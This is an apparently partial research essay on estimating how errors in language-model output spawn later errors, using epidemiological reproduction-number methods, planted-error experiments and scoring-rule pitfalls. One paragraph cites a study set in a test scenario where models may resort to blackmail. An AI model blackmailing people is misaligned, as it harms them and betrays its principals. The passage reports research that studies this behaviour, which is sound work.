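If g is linear, g(f) = a + bf with b below 1, the fraction settles at a/(1 − b), which is the long-run rate ν/(1 − R) with b in place of R. In a long text, errors average b offspring each, but early errors have far more than late ones because they are present while the text is short and each error is a larger share of it. An error at position s in a text of n tokens has about b × ln(n/s) offspring, which is 4.6b for an error 1% of the way through and 0.7b for one at the midpoint.

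Early errors can affect the fraction of bad tokens for a very long time. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) shows that between lengths t₀ and t, the typical gap between this fraction and its final value is multiplied by (t₀/t)^(1−b). Suppose half of the first 100 tokens are bad and the fraction will eventually settle at 5%. After 10,000 tokens, it is 9.5% if b is 0.5 and 33% if b is 0.9.

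Franchini also calculates what happens when a checker screens new items before they enter a growing memory. The same formula applies if a program screens each step of a text before the model continues from it. With g(f) = 0.08 + 0.75f, the bad fraction settles at 32% without a checker. A checker that lets through 20% of bad steps and 90% of good ones would reduce this to 9.5% if applied once to the finished text, and to 2.3% if applied during generation. The reduction is larger during generation because a cleaner context also leads the model to produce fewer bad steps.

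### Two stable states

A curve that bends can cross the diagonal more than once. In one of Franchini's examples, each customer looks at three earlier purchases and follows the majority with probability p, and otherwise buys the other product. If p is above 5/6, there are two stable outcomes. At p = 0.9, one product ends up with either 15% or 85% of the market, and chance among the first customers can decide which.

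Text would probably be less symmetrical. A made-up curve with more plausible numbers is

g(f) = 0.01 + 0.8f²/(f² + 0.09)

The curve meets the diagonal at 1.1%, 12% and 68%. Its slope is below 1 at 1.1% and 68%, so a text can settle into a good state with about 1% bad tokens or a bad state with about 68%. The slope is about 1.6 at 12%, which makes 12% a tipping point. The fraction of bad tokens tends to fall toward 1.1% if it starts below 12% and rise toward 68% if it starts above.

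Two bad tokens among the first ten raise the fraction of bad tokens to 20%, past the 12% tipping point, and the text will probably get worse, whereas two among the first 1,000 make almost no difference. A text with 1% errors at token 1,000 would need about 125 bad tokens in a row to reach the tipping point. If the prompt also counts toward the fraction, it can reduce the effect of early errors. After a prompt of 100 correct tokens, the model would have to begin with 14 bad ones to reach the tipping point.

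An estimate of R from texts in the good state alone would not reveal that a burst of errors near the beginning can lead to a mostly bad text. The slope of the curve in that state is about 0.2, so an extra error leads to few others. A branching process with R = 0.2 predicts lines of 1.25 errors on average, which is a fair description of isolated errors.

Language models have a self-sustaining bad state in which they repeat the same passage until they reach the length limit. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave eleven open models passages repeated up to 200 times and measured the probability of another copy, which rose steeply over the first few repetitions. The feedback is similar to that of an urn process, but it depends on the number of copies in a row rather than the fraction of bad tokens in the whole text.

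Whether a model can leave such a loop depends on how the program picks tokens. If it samples from the full vocabulary, a different continuation is always possible. Many programs instead use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a set total probability, such as 90%. At that setting, once the loop's next token reaches 90% by itself, it is the only candidate and the model cannot leave the loop. Chen and Wang found that, with this setting, between 71% and 100% of the passages they tested were locked in this way through the last ten repetitions, compared with none under unrestricted sampling.

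Even with a 0.1% chance of escape per repetition, 82% of loops are still running after 200 more repetitions. Chen and Wang propose a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred, so that the loop's advantage eventually disappears. When they added it to DRY, a widely used method for preventing repetition, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to 0 in 1,800 generated texts.

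## Estimating the reproduction number from recorded text

The formulas so far treat R as known. Researchers can estimate it for a real language model by adapting the methods epidemiologists use to estimate a disease's R from records of who fell ill and when. In text, a case is an error found by a judge (a person or program that checks the text). Nobody directly observes an infection, which is one error causing another. The serial interval of a disease is the time between a patient's first symptoms and those of someone they infected. In text, it is the number of tokens between an error and its offspring. The distribution of these distances, w(k), is the memory kernel φ(k) divided by its sum, R.

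| Method | What the researcher records | What the researcher must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Counting offspring | Every error and its parent | Which errors are roots |
| Tree sizes | The number of errors descended from each root | A family of offspring distributions |
| Timing | The position of every error | Which errors are roots, and the distribution w(k) |
| Hawkes likelihood | The position of every error | A shape for the kernel and for the base rate |
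| Regression over several lags | The number of errors found in each block of text | A constant base rate, and errors that depend only on the previous block |

Researchers developed these methods for epidemics, earthquakes, financial markets and brain activity, and hardly anyone has tried them on generated text.

### Counting offspring and measuring trees

The most direct method is to give every error a parent, unless it is a root, and to average the number of offspring. As in a single tree, every error except a root is an offspring, so a set of texts with N errors in m trees contains N − m offspring. The average per error is

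(N − m)/N = 1 − m/N = 1 − 1/(mean tree size)

This estimate is always below 1, because m is at least 1. The method works well when the true R is below 1, since the mean size of a complete tree is then 1/(1 − R) and the formula gives back R. But it cannot detect a supercritical process, because it would return a number below 1 even if the true R were 3.

The estimate of R is still too low if it includes trees that were growing when the text stopped. Suppose each error causes exactly two others and the text has room for three generations after the root. The tree then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 errors and 14 offspring, an average of 0.93. The eight errors in the last generation had no room to produce offspring. Excluding them leaves seven errors with 14 offspring, which gives the correct R of 2. Statisticians call this problem censoring. In real text, a researcher could include only errors followed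 by at least 500 tokens and count their offspring within the first 500. The estimate can then exceed 1, although it misses any offspring further away.

The formula also shows that the estimate of R depends on how many errors are roots, not on which error is the parent of which. In the pencil problem, attributing the wrong price directly to the 398 instead of to the wrong share leaves the estimate at 3/4, but counting the wrong price as a root lowers it to 1/2.

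Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains*, analyzed records of 209 monkeypox cases in 125 clusters from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some clusters included several people who had caught the virus from animals. Counting those people as separate roots gives 147 chains of infection and an R of 0.30, while treating each cluster as one chain would give 0.40. Attributing several unrelated mistakes in a long text to the first one would overestimate R in the same way.

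Since the average depends only on N and m, a researcher can record the size of each tree without recording the parents. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith show that, with negative binomial offspring, the maximum likelihood estimate of R (the value that makes the data most probable) is 1 − 1/(mean tree size) whether one has the full family trees or only their sizes.

The sizes also contain information about how uneven the offspring are. For a mean of R and a dispersion of a, the probability that a tree has n errors is

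P(W = n) = Γ(an + n − 1)/(Γ(an) Γ(n + 1)) × (R/a)^(n−1)/(1 + R/a)^(an+n−1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. Multiplying these probabilities over all the trees gives the likelihood, and a computer can search for the R and a that make it largest. If two sets of trees have the same mean size, the more uneven process has more isolated errors and more very large trees, with fewer in between. For monkeypox, tree sizes gave a dispersion of 0.36 and contact tracing gave 0.33. Lloyd-Smith and co-workers had found in 2005 that the negative binomial fits a range of infectious diseases. Its variance is R(1 + R/a), so at R = 0.8 a dispersion of 0.1 gives a variance of 7.2, compared with 0.8 for Poisson offspring.

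This unevenness makes R hard to estimate precisely. *Comparing methods for estimating R0 from the size distribution of subcritical transmission chains* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) estimates an R of 0.82 from 274 measles cases in 49 Canadian outbreaks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.13. A single outbreak accounted for 155 of the cases, and without it the estimate falls to 0.60. The interval extends past 1 because all 49 outbreaks could have died out by chance even if R were slightly above 1.

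Anyone comparing R between two language models should also estimate the dispersion. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated pairs of data sets with identical parameters, based on the monkeypox data. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time reported a difference in R in 10% to 16% of comparisons when it assumed too little variation in the number of offspring.

Tree sizes can reveal an R above 1 if the likelihood treats an unfinished tree as "at least this large" instead of as complete. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* makes an adjustment of this kind for clusters of infection that were still open on the last day of data. For a simple version, suppose that offspring are Poisson and that 31 of 100 trees are large and still growing when their texts end. Solving the take-off equation s = 1 − e^(−Rs) for R gives

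R = −ln(1 − s)/s = −ln(0.69)/0.31 ≈ 1.2

Discarding the 31 unfinished trees would bring back the misleading 0.82 of the earlier example.

Working out which errors belong to the same tree takes the most work. Tran-Kiem and Bedford (2024), in *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity*, group infections by the pathogen's genetic sequence. A wrong figure could serve as a similar marker in text, since lines that reuse 398 pencils probably have the same root. But whenever the model calculates with a wrong figure, it produces a new one. The wrong cost of $199 would therefore fall into a different group, and groups of identical figures would be smaller than the trees they belong to.

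### Using the distances between errors

If nobody has traced the parents, the positions of the errors offer a clue, because an error three tokens back is a likelier parent than one three pages back. Wallinga and Teunis (2004), in *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Reveal Similar Impacts of Control Measures*, used this idea to follow R through the SARS outbreaks of 2003. *Measles transmission during a large outbreak in California* writes out the formulas. In terms of text, the probability that error j is the parent of a later error i is

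p_ij = w(t_i − t_j)/(the sum of w(t_i − t_j′) over all earlier errors j′)

where t_i is the position of error i. The estimated number of offspring of error j is the sum of p_ij over all later errors.

Suppose errors occur at tokens 100, 103 and 110, and the kernel shrinks by a tenth with each token. The error at 103 has only one possible parent. The error at 110 has two, 7 and 10 tokens away, and the formula gives them probabilities of 58% and 42%. The estimated numbers of offspring are therefore 1.42, 0.58 and 0. Their average is 2/3, the same as if the parents had been assigned by hand. Each error that isn't a root adds one to the total number of offspring, however that one is divided among possible parents, so the average over a whole text is again 1 − 1/(mean tree size).

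The method adds a trend in R, which can be above 1 early in the text and fall later. Censoring causes part of that fall. *Factors driving norovirus transmission in long-term care facilities*, which applies the method to 107 outbreaks, notes that patients who fall ill on the last day of an outbreak always get an R of 0. The last error in a text also gets an R of 0. *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS* (Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues, 2006) develops a correction for offspring that have not yet appeared.

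Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*, avoid the wait by looking backward. If I_t is the number of new cases on day t, their estimate is

R_t = I_t/(w(1)I_{t−1} + w(2)I_{t−2} + w(3)I_{t−3} + …)

The denominator is the number of earlier cases, weighted by how infectious each is now. Cori and colleagues compare the two approaches to two ways of measuring how long people live. We can know the actual lifespan of people born in 2013 only after they have all died, but we can calculate life expectancy in 2013 at once from that year's death rates. For text, I_t could be the number of texts in a large sample that have an error at token t. The number of offspring an error will have falls to zero near the end of a text, but R_t can stay the same because it measures how strongly earlier errors affect that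 position.

Counting fresh errors in the numerator can make this estimate far too high. Suppose the error rate in 10,000 texts has settled at 0.5%, giving about 50 errors at each position. The weights w(k) add up to 1, so the denominator is also 50 and the estimated R_t is 1. The estimate would be 1 for any constant error rate, even if no error had ever caused another. In the earlier example with R = 0.8 and a base rate of 0.1%, 10 of the 50 errors at each position are fresh, and leaving them out of the numerator gives the correct value, 40/50 = 0.8. Thompson, Stockwin and colleagues (2019), in *Improved inference of time-varying reproduction numbers during infectious disease outbreaks*, call accounting for imported cases "vital" for this reason.

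Epidemiologists can often identify an imported case from the patient's travels. In text, someone has to judge whether each wrong line follows from an earlier one, and a researcher with those judgments could count offspring without using the lines' positions. The timing methods are therefore most useful for finding out whether R changes along a text.

Estimating R also requires the kernel w(k), which would have to come from a smaller set of carefully traced errors or from an experiment. The distances and the counts must use the same unit. If a judge reports only how many errors each step of working contains, a kernel measured in tokens is little use. In *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) address this problem for epidemics by reconstructing daily cases from coarser reports. A mixed sample can also distort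 the trend. In *Time-varying reproductive number estimation for practical application in structured populations*, Clancey and Lofgren (2025) simulated an outbreak across two populations in a university town and found that the estimated R fell below 1 too early when the calculation ignored the division.

### Fitting a Hawkes process

A Hawkes fit estimates the base rate, R and the kernel together, so it doesn't require anyone to identify the roots. Let λ_t be the chance that token t is bad given the errors before it, which follows from the base rate ν and the kernel φ(k) = R × w(k) as before. The probability of the whole record is the product of λ_t over the bad tokens and 1 − λ_t over the good ones. Its logarithm is

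log L = (sum of ln λ_t over bad tokens) + (sum of ln(1 − λ_t) over good tokens)

The researcher chooses a form for w, such as exponential decay, and searches for the parameters that maximize log L. Laub and colleagues give the continuous-time version, in which an integral of the rate replaces the sum over good tokens.

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains five errors. A constant error rate of 0.5% predicts about five errors, but so does the Hawkes process with a base rate of 0.1% and an R of 0.8, so only the spacing of the errors can distinguish the two. If the errors are 200 tokens apart, each error had a probability of 0.5% under the constant rate and only 0.1% under the Hawkes process, which makes the record about 3,000 times more probable under the constant rate. If they are three tokens apart, every error after the first had a probability between 7% and 17% under the Hawkes process,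 which makes the record tens of thousands of times more probable under the Hawkes process.

The fitted model also gives each error a probability ν/λ_t of being a root. With these parameters and only one earlier error, an error has a 1.5% chance of being a root if it comes three tokens after the earlier one, and a 69% chance if it comes 50 tokens after. This is Wallinga and Teunis's calculation with "no parent" added to the list of candidate parents. The expectation-maximization algorithm, a common fitting method, alternates between calculating these probabilities and using them to update ν, R and the kernel.

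Unlike a count of offspring, the fit can return an R above 1, but it needs many errors. Santos, Lemmerich and Helic (2021), in *Surfacing Estimation Uncertainty in the Decay Parameters of Hawkes Processes with Exponential Kernels*, generated repeated data sets from the same process and found that the likelihood is a noisy, uneven function of the kernel's decay rate, and that its peak is not always at the true value. Fitting a text with five errors could therefore produce almost any kernel, so a researcher would have to fit many texts at once. Even then, the fit can measure the kernel only over distances that the texts contain, and the rest of R is extrapolated from the kernel shape the researcher chose.

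The fit is sensitive to how the judge marks errors. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) studied a stock exchange's data feed that grouped trading events into packages about a second apart. When they spread the events in each package over a much shorter interval, the estimated R approached 0.86, both for simulated data with a true R of 0.5 and for data in which no event caused another. A judge who marks every token of a wrong number also groups events this way. If every wrong number is three tokens long, two in three bad tokens directly follow another bad token, and R per token appears to be at least 0.67 even if no wrong number leads to another. Counting each wrong number as one error removes the problem.

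### Errors the judge misses

If the judge misses an error, one tree can be split into two. For example, if the judge overlooks the wrong share of 33.17 pencils, the wrong price of $16.58 may look like a new mistake. The record then contains three errors, two of them roots, and the estimated R falls from 3/4 to 1/3. If the judge instead traces the price back to the 398, the estimate is 2/3.

Estimates of the reproduction number based on tree sizes change little when a moderate number of errors are missed at random, partly because the smallest trees disappear from the record. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that about half of all cases often had to be missed before the estimate dropped by 0.1.

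Estimates of R can also be too high. If the discovery of one case leads investigators to the rest of its chain, large chains are much more likely to be recorded. Studies of reasoning errors are prone to this bias when they examine only texts with a wrong final answer. Suppose that 80 of 100 root errors cause no further errors and the other 20 cause two each. There are 140 errors in total, and R is 40/140, or 0.29. If the texts with a wrong answer contain all 20 of the roots that caused further errors but only 8 of the other 80, the sample has 28 trees and 68 errors, and the estimate is 40/68, or 0.59.

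Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, found a way to correct for random misses without knowing how many there are. Let A_t be the number of errors in block t of a text, where a block might be a step of working. If each error causes m errors on average in the next block and h fresh ones arrive, then

E[A_{t+1} | A_t] = mA_t + h

and a regression of each block's count on the previous one has a slope of m. Over k blocks the slope is m^k. Now suppose the judge finds a random fraction α of the errors. The covariance between two blocks shrinks by a factor of α², whatever the distance between them. The variance of the counts shrinks by less, because random detection adds noise of its own. Every slope is therefore too small by the same factor b:

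r_k = b × m^k

In simulated networks with m = 0.9, the one-step slope was 0.312 when 10% of the units were visible and 0.047 when 1% were. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this bias. But each slope is still m times the one before it. If the first slope is 0.312, the formula predicts 0.281 and 0.253 for the next two.

The correction also works on real data. Germany's measles reports are nearly complete, and when Wilting and Priesemann deleted some at random, the one-step estimate fell while the estimate from several lags stayed the same. For 50 neurons in a cat's visual cortex, the one-step estimate was 0.271 and the estimate from several lags was 0.984. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) explains that missing events weaken correlations at every lag but don't change how fast they fade as the lag grows.

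For text, m equals R only if offspring appear in the next block. With the kernel that starts at 8 percentage points and shrinks by a tenth per token, R is 0.8, but correlations between errors fade by a factor of 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 per token. The regression would give 0.98 for blocks of one token, about 0.82 for blocks of ten and 0.13 for blocks of a hundred. All of these are below 1, and with this kernel they pass 1 exactly when R does. Converting them into R requires the kernel's own rate of decay: (0.98 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8.

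The method also assumes that the judge misses errors at random and that the base rate is constant. If some texts have a higher error rate throughout, their blocks correlate at every distance, which makes the estimate of m close to 1. *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) describes a partial remedy for repeated trials, calculating the average and the slopes within each trial before combining them. Each generated text would count as one trial.

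### Hard passages look like contagion

Varying difficulty is the most serious problem for all methods that infer causes from the positions of errors. Suppose a model writes passages of 100 tokens. Half the passages are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per token, and half are hard, with a rate of 5%. Errors within a passage are independent, so R is 0. The average error rate is 2.55%, but the rate at later tokens in the same passage as an error is 4.9%, because that passage is very likely to be a hard one. On average, about 50 tokens of the passage remain after an error, so an error is followed by roughly 1.2 more errors within its passage than a randomly chosen token is. Someone who treated this excess as causal would conclude that each error leads, on average, to more than one other, directly or through its offspring.

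A Hawkes fit can greatly overestimate R when the event rate changes over time. Filimonov and Sornette simulated trading days on which events were independent and only the daily rate varied, as it did in real markets. The true R was 0, but the fit returned values close to 1 over almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012. The error also occurs when there is real self-excitation. When they joined a series with an R of 0.5 to one with an R of 0.3, the estimate for the combined series was 0.8, higher than either. With R at 0.5 in both halves, a 40% difference in the base rate was enough to produce an estimate of 0.9. The usual test of fit, which checks whether the model leaves any unexplained pattern in the timing, did not reject the false results.

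Letting the base rate vary along the text could correct this, but it risks underestimating R instead. If the base rate can rise wherever errors are common, every cluster will look like a hard passage, and the estimated R will fall toward 0 even if errors do cause each other. Filimonov and Sornette found that adjusting for the average daily pattern worked when the base rate varied slowly and weakly, and failed when it varied strongly. For text, a separate measure of difficulty would help, such as the error rate of other models on the same step, because it doesn't come from the errors under study.

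Unlike epidemiologists, who cannot run the same epidemic twice, researchers who work with language models can generate a thousand answers to one question and compare the answers that went wrong at step 2 with those that did not. If the first group has more errors at step 5, the difficulty of the question cannot be the reason, since all the answers share it. But some answers may use a harder method, which would make errors more likely at both steps. To rule that out, an experimenter has to insert errors into randomly chosen answers.

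## Estimating the reproduction number by planting errors

To measure how many later errors one error causes, an experimenter can copy a text that is correct so far and plant one error in the copy. In the pencil problem, the original would give 17 × 24 as 408 and the copy would give it as 398. The model then continues each version many times, say 100, and a judge counts the later errors. The two versions are identical up to the changed figure, so apart from chance, only the planted error can explain a difference between their average counts.

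### From extra errors to R

Let D be that difference, the average number of extra errors per planted error, not counting the planted error itself. If each error adds a fixed amount to the chance of later ones, fresh errors are equally common in both copies and cancel out, so the extra errors are the planted error's descendants. An error and its descendants number 1/(1 − R) on average when R is below 1, which gives

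D = 1/(1 − R) − 1 = R/(1 − R)

Solving for R gives

R = D/(1 + D)

If the continuations average 2 errors for the clean copies and 5 for the corrupted ones, D is 3 and R is 0.75. The process is subcritical even though each planted error leads to three more on average, because only 0.75 of those are its direct offspring and the rest descend from them.

This is the estimate from tree sizes in another form, so it also can never exceed 1. Suppose the true R is 1.2. With room for five generations, D is about 8.9 and the formula gives 0.90. With room for ten, D is about 31 and the formula gives 0.97. One safeguard is to lengthen the continuations and check whether D levels off, as it does when R is below 1, or keeps growing at an increasing rate, as it does when R is above 1.

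Recording where the extra errors occur avoids the limit altogether. Let ψ(k) be the extra chance of an error k tokens after the planted one. It includes indirect effects, and subtracting them leaves the memory kernel:

φ(k) = ψ(k) − [φ(1)ψ(k−1) + φ(2)ψ(k−2) + … + φ(k−1)ψ(1)]

These values sum to R, whether R is above or below 1. For the kernel that starts at 8 percentage points and shrinks by 10% per token, ψ also starts at 8 points but shrinks by only 2% per token, because the offspring cause further errors. ψ sums to D = 4, which gives the correct R of 0.8. A judge who stopped counting after 50 tokens would find a D of about 2.5 and an R of 0.72.

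These estimates need a lot of text. With Poisson offspring and R = 0.75, a planted error has an average of 3 descendants, with a standard deviation of about 7. Even without noise from fresh errors, 100 continuations would give a 95% interval for R from about 0.62 to 0.81. Those continuations would also all follow the same error in the same place, so estimating a general value of R requires many different texts.

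### What experimenters have measured

Experimenters have altered steps in chains of thought, and Sinha and co-authors altered a model's record of its own earlier answers. Few of them set out to measure anything like R, but some came close.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, asked models to translate DNA sequences by replacing each letter with its fixed partner. The right letter at each position depends only on the input, so a mistake does not logically make later letters wrong. They changed some of the letters a model had already written and had it generate the next one again. The chance of a correct next letter fell by 23 percentage points on average when the changes made the earlier output worse, and rose by 12 points when they made it better.

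Amit and colleagues regenerated only one letter each time, so they measured direct effects and not D. Across the whole range, accuracy on the next letter rose by about 0.42 percentage points for each one-point rise in the percentage of earlier letters that were correct. In the linear urn model this slope is b, the average number of offspring per error in a long text, so b would be about 0.4. Amit and colleagues did not make this conversion, and it is rough because the measured relationship is curved.

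Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, followed planted errors for longer. They gave a chatbot with a long-term memory either a correct or a wrong version of one of its replies and continued the conversation for 12 turns. In two 7-billion-parameter models, the wrong version raised the chance of the same error in the next reply by 58 and 64 percentage points. By the twelfth turn, the effect had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

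If the effect shrank by the same fraction at every turn, these figures would give D values of roughly 2.6 and 3.2, and R values of 0.72 and 0.76 per turn. Those values could be too low, because Xiao and colleagues counted only returns of the same error, not the new mistakes it led to. They could also be too high, because the experimenters dropped conversations in which the wrong reply never entered the memory.

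The choice of judge can hide most of a planted error's effect. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one detail in an agent's first tool call (a request to an outside program), for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. When three language models judged the same answers against brief descriptions of the tasks, the increase was only 2.5 points. Two of the seven agents seemed almost unaffected, but one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rarely ran a tool, so there was usually no call to corrupt.

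### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Planting errors gives a useful estimate of R only if models respond to planted errors as they do to their own, and there is evidence that they don't. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on worked solutions in which a planted mistake was followed by an acknowledgment of the mistake and the correct step. In Sudoku, one model then recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors made by a version of itself trained on correct solutions. In multiplication, the corresponding rates for another model were 83% and 20%.

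The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 candidate errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and the candidates included the model's exact error at least 95% of the time. Their explanation is that a model's own errors depend on the context. A model goes wrong where the wrong step is plausible in context, which is also where it is least likely to detect the error. If models without this special training behave similarly, they will correct planted errors more often than their own, and the estimate of R will be too low.

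Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar difference for sentences that were not errors. In a test scenario where models may resort to blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other texts had little effect on the decision, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also sometimes detect inserted text in their replies and depart from it.

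Suppose a planted error is so conspicuous that it has only 0.3 offspring on average, while the model's own errors have 0.8. Then D is 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5, and the formula gives an R of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

A better method is to let the model make the error. The experimenter samples the next step many times from the same correct text, picks some wrong versions and some correct ones that attempt the same calculation, and has the model continue from each. The text before that step is identical, so which version the model writes depends only on chance. The drawback is that rare errors take many samples to find, about 1,000 each if the model gets the step wrong once in 1,000 attempts.

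### Repairing errors instead of planting them

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, removed a model's errors instead of planting them. They gave models chains of one to eight tool calls. Each tool turned one whole number into another using a formula hidden from the model. The model had to pass each result unchanged to the next tool, which it chose based on whether the result was even or odd. A wrong choice produced a wrong number, which could change every later choice.

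The experimenters tested each model in free running and in a clean condition, where they supplied the correct history before every call, as in teacher forcing. They defined the propagation loss as the share of clean accuracy that disappears in free running:

loss = 1 − (free-running accuracy)/(clean accuracy)

The table gives the results for llama-3.1-8b, a small open model from Meta.

| Calls in the chain | Clean accuracy | Free-running accuracy | Propagation loss | 89% interval for the loss |
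|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 | 0.082 to 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.311 to 0.474 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 | 0.607 to 0.766 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 | 0.574 to 0.772 |

Clean accuracy falls somewhat in longer chains, so length makes the task harder even without earlier mistakes. Free-running accuracy falls much further. With six calls, llama-3.1-8b's free-running accuracy is less than a third of its clean accuracy.

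Another small model, allam-2-7b, had almost the same loss at that length, 0.684, but it tended to choose the tool that the rule excluded, so it was not really doing the task. The samples were small, with 65 six-call chains for llama-3.1-8b and 40 for allam-2-7b. Three larger open models made few errors or none. Qwen3.6-27b got all 298 of its free-running calls right, so there were no errors whose spread could be measured.

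### How the scoring rule can decide the result

Noorain and colleagues' main finding is that their scoring rule determined in advance how damaging an error would appear, so the loss of 0.686 does not show that errors do enormous damage. Under exact-match scoring, a call is correct only if it matches the corresponding call in a perfect run. Suppose the perfect run has reached the number 52,310 and the model, after one wrong choice, has 48,007. The model should then pass 48,007 to the tool for odd numbers, but exact matching counts this as an error. It accepts only a call containing 52,310, which the model cannot produce because the number has not appeared in its run and the formulas needed to compute it are hidden.

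By this rule, 0 of the 869 calls made after an earlier error were correct. Noorain and colleagues had wanted to estimate two parameters. Severity is the proportion by which an earlier error lowers accuracy:

severity = 1 − (accuracy after an error)/(accuracy in a clean context)

Recovery is the chance of returning to the correct course. Exact matching fixes severity at 1. It also makes recovery impossible to measure, because a model could return only by guessing the right number, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per call. The results would be the same whether a model often tried to correct itself or never did.

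Fitting a statistical model does not reveal the problem. Noorain and colleagues fitted one and got severities of 0.92 and 0.73 for a quantity that was exactly 1 in their data, yet the fit passed the usual checks. Gurram withdrew an earlier result for a similar reason. The test counted an error as having spread only if the final answer was wrong, so the proportion of spread errors that led to wrong answers was 1 by construction.

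Exact matching also builds into the data LeCun's assumption that errors are never repaired. If each call is correct with probability 0.572 and the first error makes all later calls wrong, average accuracy over six calls is about 21%, not far from the 17.9% that llama-3.1-8b achieved. This agreement is therefore not evidence that real errors can't be repaired.

Each call should instead be scored against the model's actual state. In the example, passing 48,007 to the tool for odd numbers would then be correct. Noorain and colleagues rescored their stored outputs this way and found a severity of 0.149 for llama-3.1-8b and 0.316 for allam-2-7b. An earlier error therefore makes these models somewhat worse at following the rule, but far less than exact matching implies. The 89% intervals are wide (0.021 to 0.268 and 0.066 to 0.503, respectively), and only these two models made enough errors to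 measure. Copying a number is also an easy task, and the effect might differ in harder ones.

A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how much R depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an experimenter plants an error in the first of six calls and clean accuracy is 0.572 throughout. Under exact matching, the corrupted copies get all five later calls wrong, while the clean copies get an average of 0.572 + 0.572² + … + 0.572⁵ = 1.25 of them right before their own errors take over. D is then 1.25 and R is 0.56. Under state-based scoring of the same texts, the difference at every call is only 0.149 times as large, so D is 0.19 and R is 0.16.

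State-based scoring also has a drawback, because it ignores wrong results that follow correctly from a wrong number. In the pencil problem, the planted 398 leads to three wrong results, so D is 3 and R is 0.75 when they are scored against the true answers. State-based scoring checks them against the figures the model is using, so it counts all three calculations as right and D is 0, although the school still gets the wrong answer. The true answers are also a fair standard here, since the model can recompute 17 × 24 from the question and any recovery would be visible.

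### A protocol for text

These experiments suggest the following procedure for measuring R.

1. Choose a unit, such as a step of working, and use it for the planted error, the later errors and the distances between them.

2. Give the judge explicit rules for what happens after a mistake, and test the judge on texts with known errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) has a similar rule, under which an error has spread to a later step only if that step relies on it as a premise. By contrast, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels a text as wrong from its first error onward. That is suitable for finding the first error, but it rules out recovery by definition.

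3. Continue the clean copy freely, without repairing its later errors, so that fresh errors and their offspring are equally common in both copies. If the corrupted copy contains inserted text, insert a correct step of the same length and style into the clean one. Use the model's own errors where they are common enough to collect.

4. Count errors over a fixed distance after the planted error, and extend this window until D stops growing. If it never stops, estimate the kernel instead of using D/(1 + D).

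5. Score every later step twice, against the true answer and against the state the model holds, and report an R for each. The first includes inherited errors and the second only new ones. Where the model has no way to reach the true answer, only the second says anything about how the model copes with its mistakes.

6. Analyze errors near the end separately, because they have little text left to affect and some models make more of them than others. In the four-call chains of Noorain and colleagues, six of the seven errors made by llama-3.3-70b were in the final call, so the model looked immune. With six calls it had a loss of 0.19. The last steps of a chain of thought may also state the answer, which the model can simply copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) handles this by corrupting early, middle and late steps separately, and by repeating the late condition without the sentence that gives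 the answer.

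## Trees of errors in reasoning traces

Planting errors shows the effects only of mistakes that an experimenter chooses. In their *FoE* study, Jiang and colleagues instead traced the family trees of errors that models made on their own. Their data allow a rough estimate of R, although what they call a "reproduction rate" is a different quantity.

Jiang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Such a model often reaches an answer, writes that it may be wrong and solves the problem again, so one trace can contain several solutions. The researchers argue that the first solution is usually the best because errors multiply as the trace gets longer.

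### From a trace to a forest

A language model judge first marks the wrong steps, using the method of Yang and colleagues. That method counts inherited errors, so any R calculated from the trees measures errors against the true answer.

The judge then looks for each error's parent by rating the earlier errors, nearest first, from 1 to 5 on how directly they led to it. The first to score at least 4 becomes the parent. If none does, the error is the root of a new tree.

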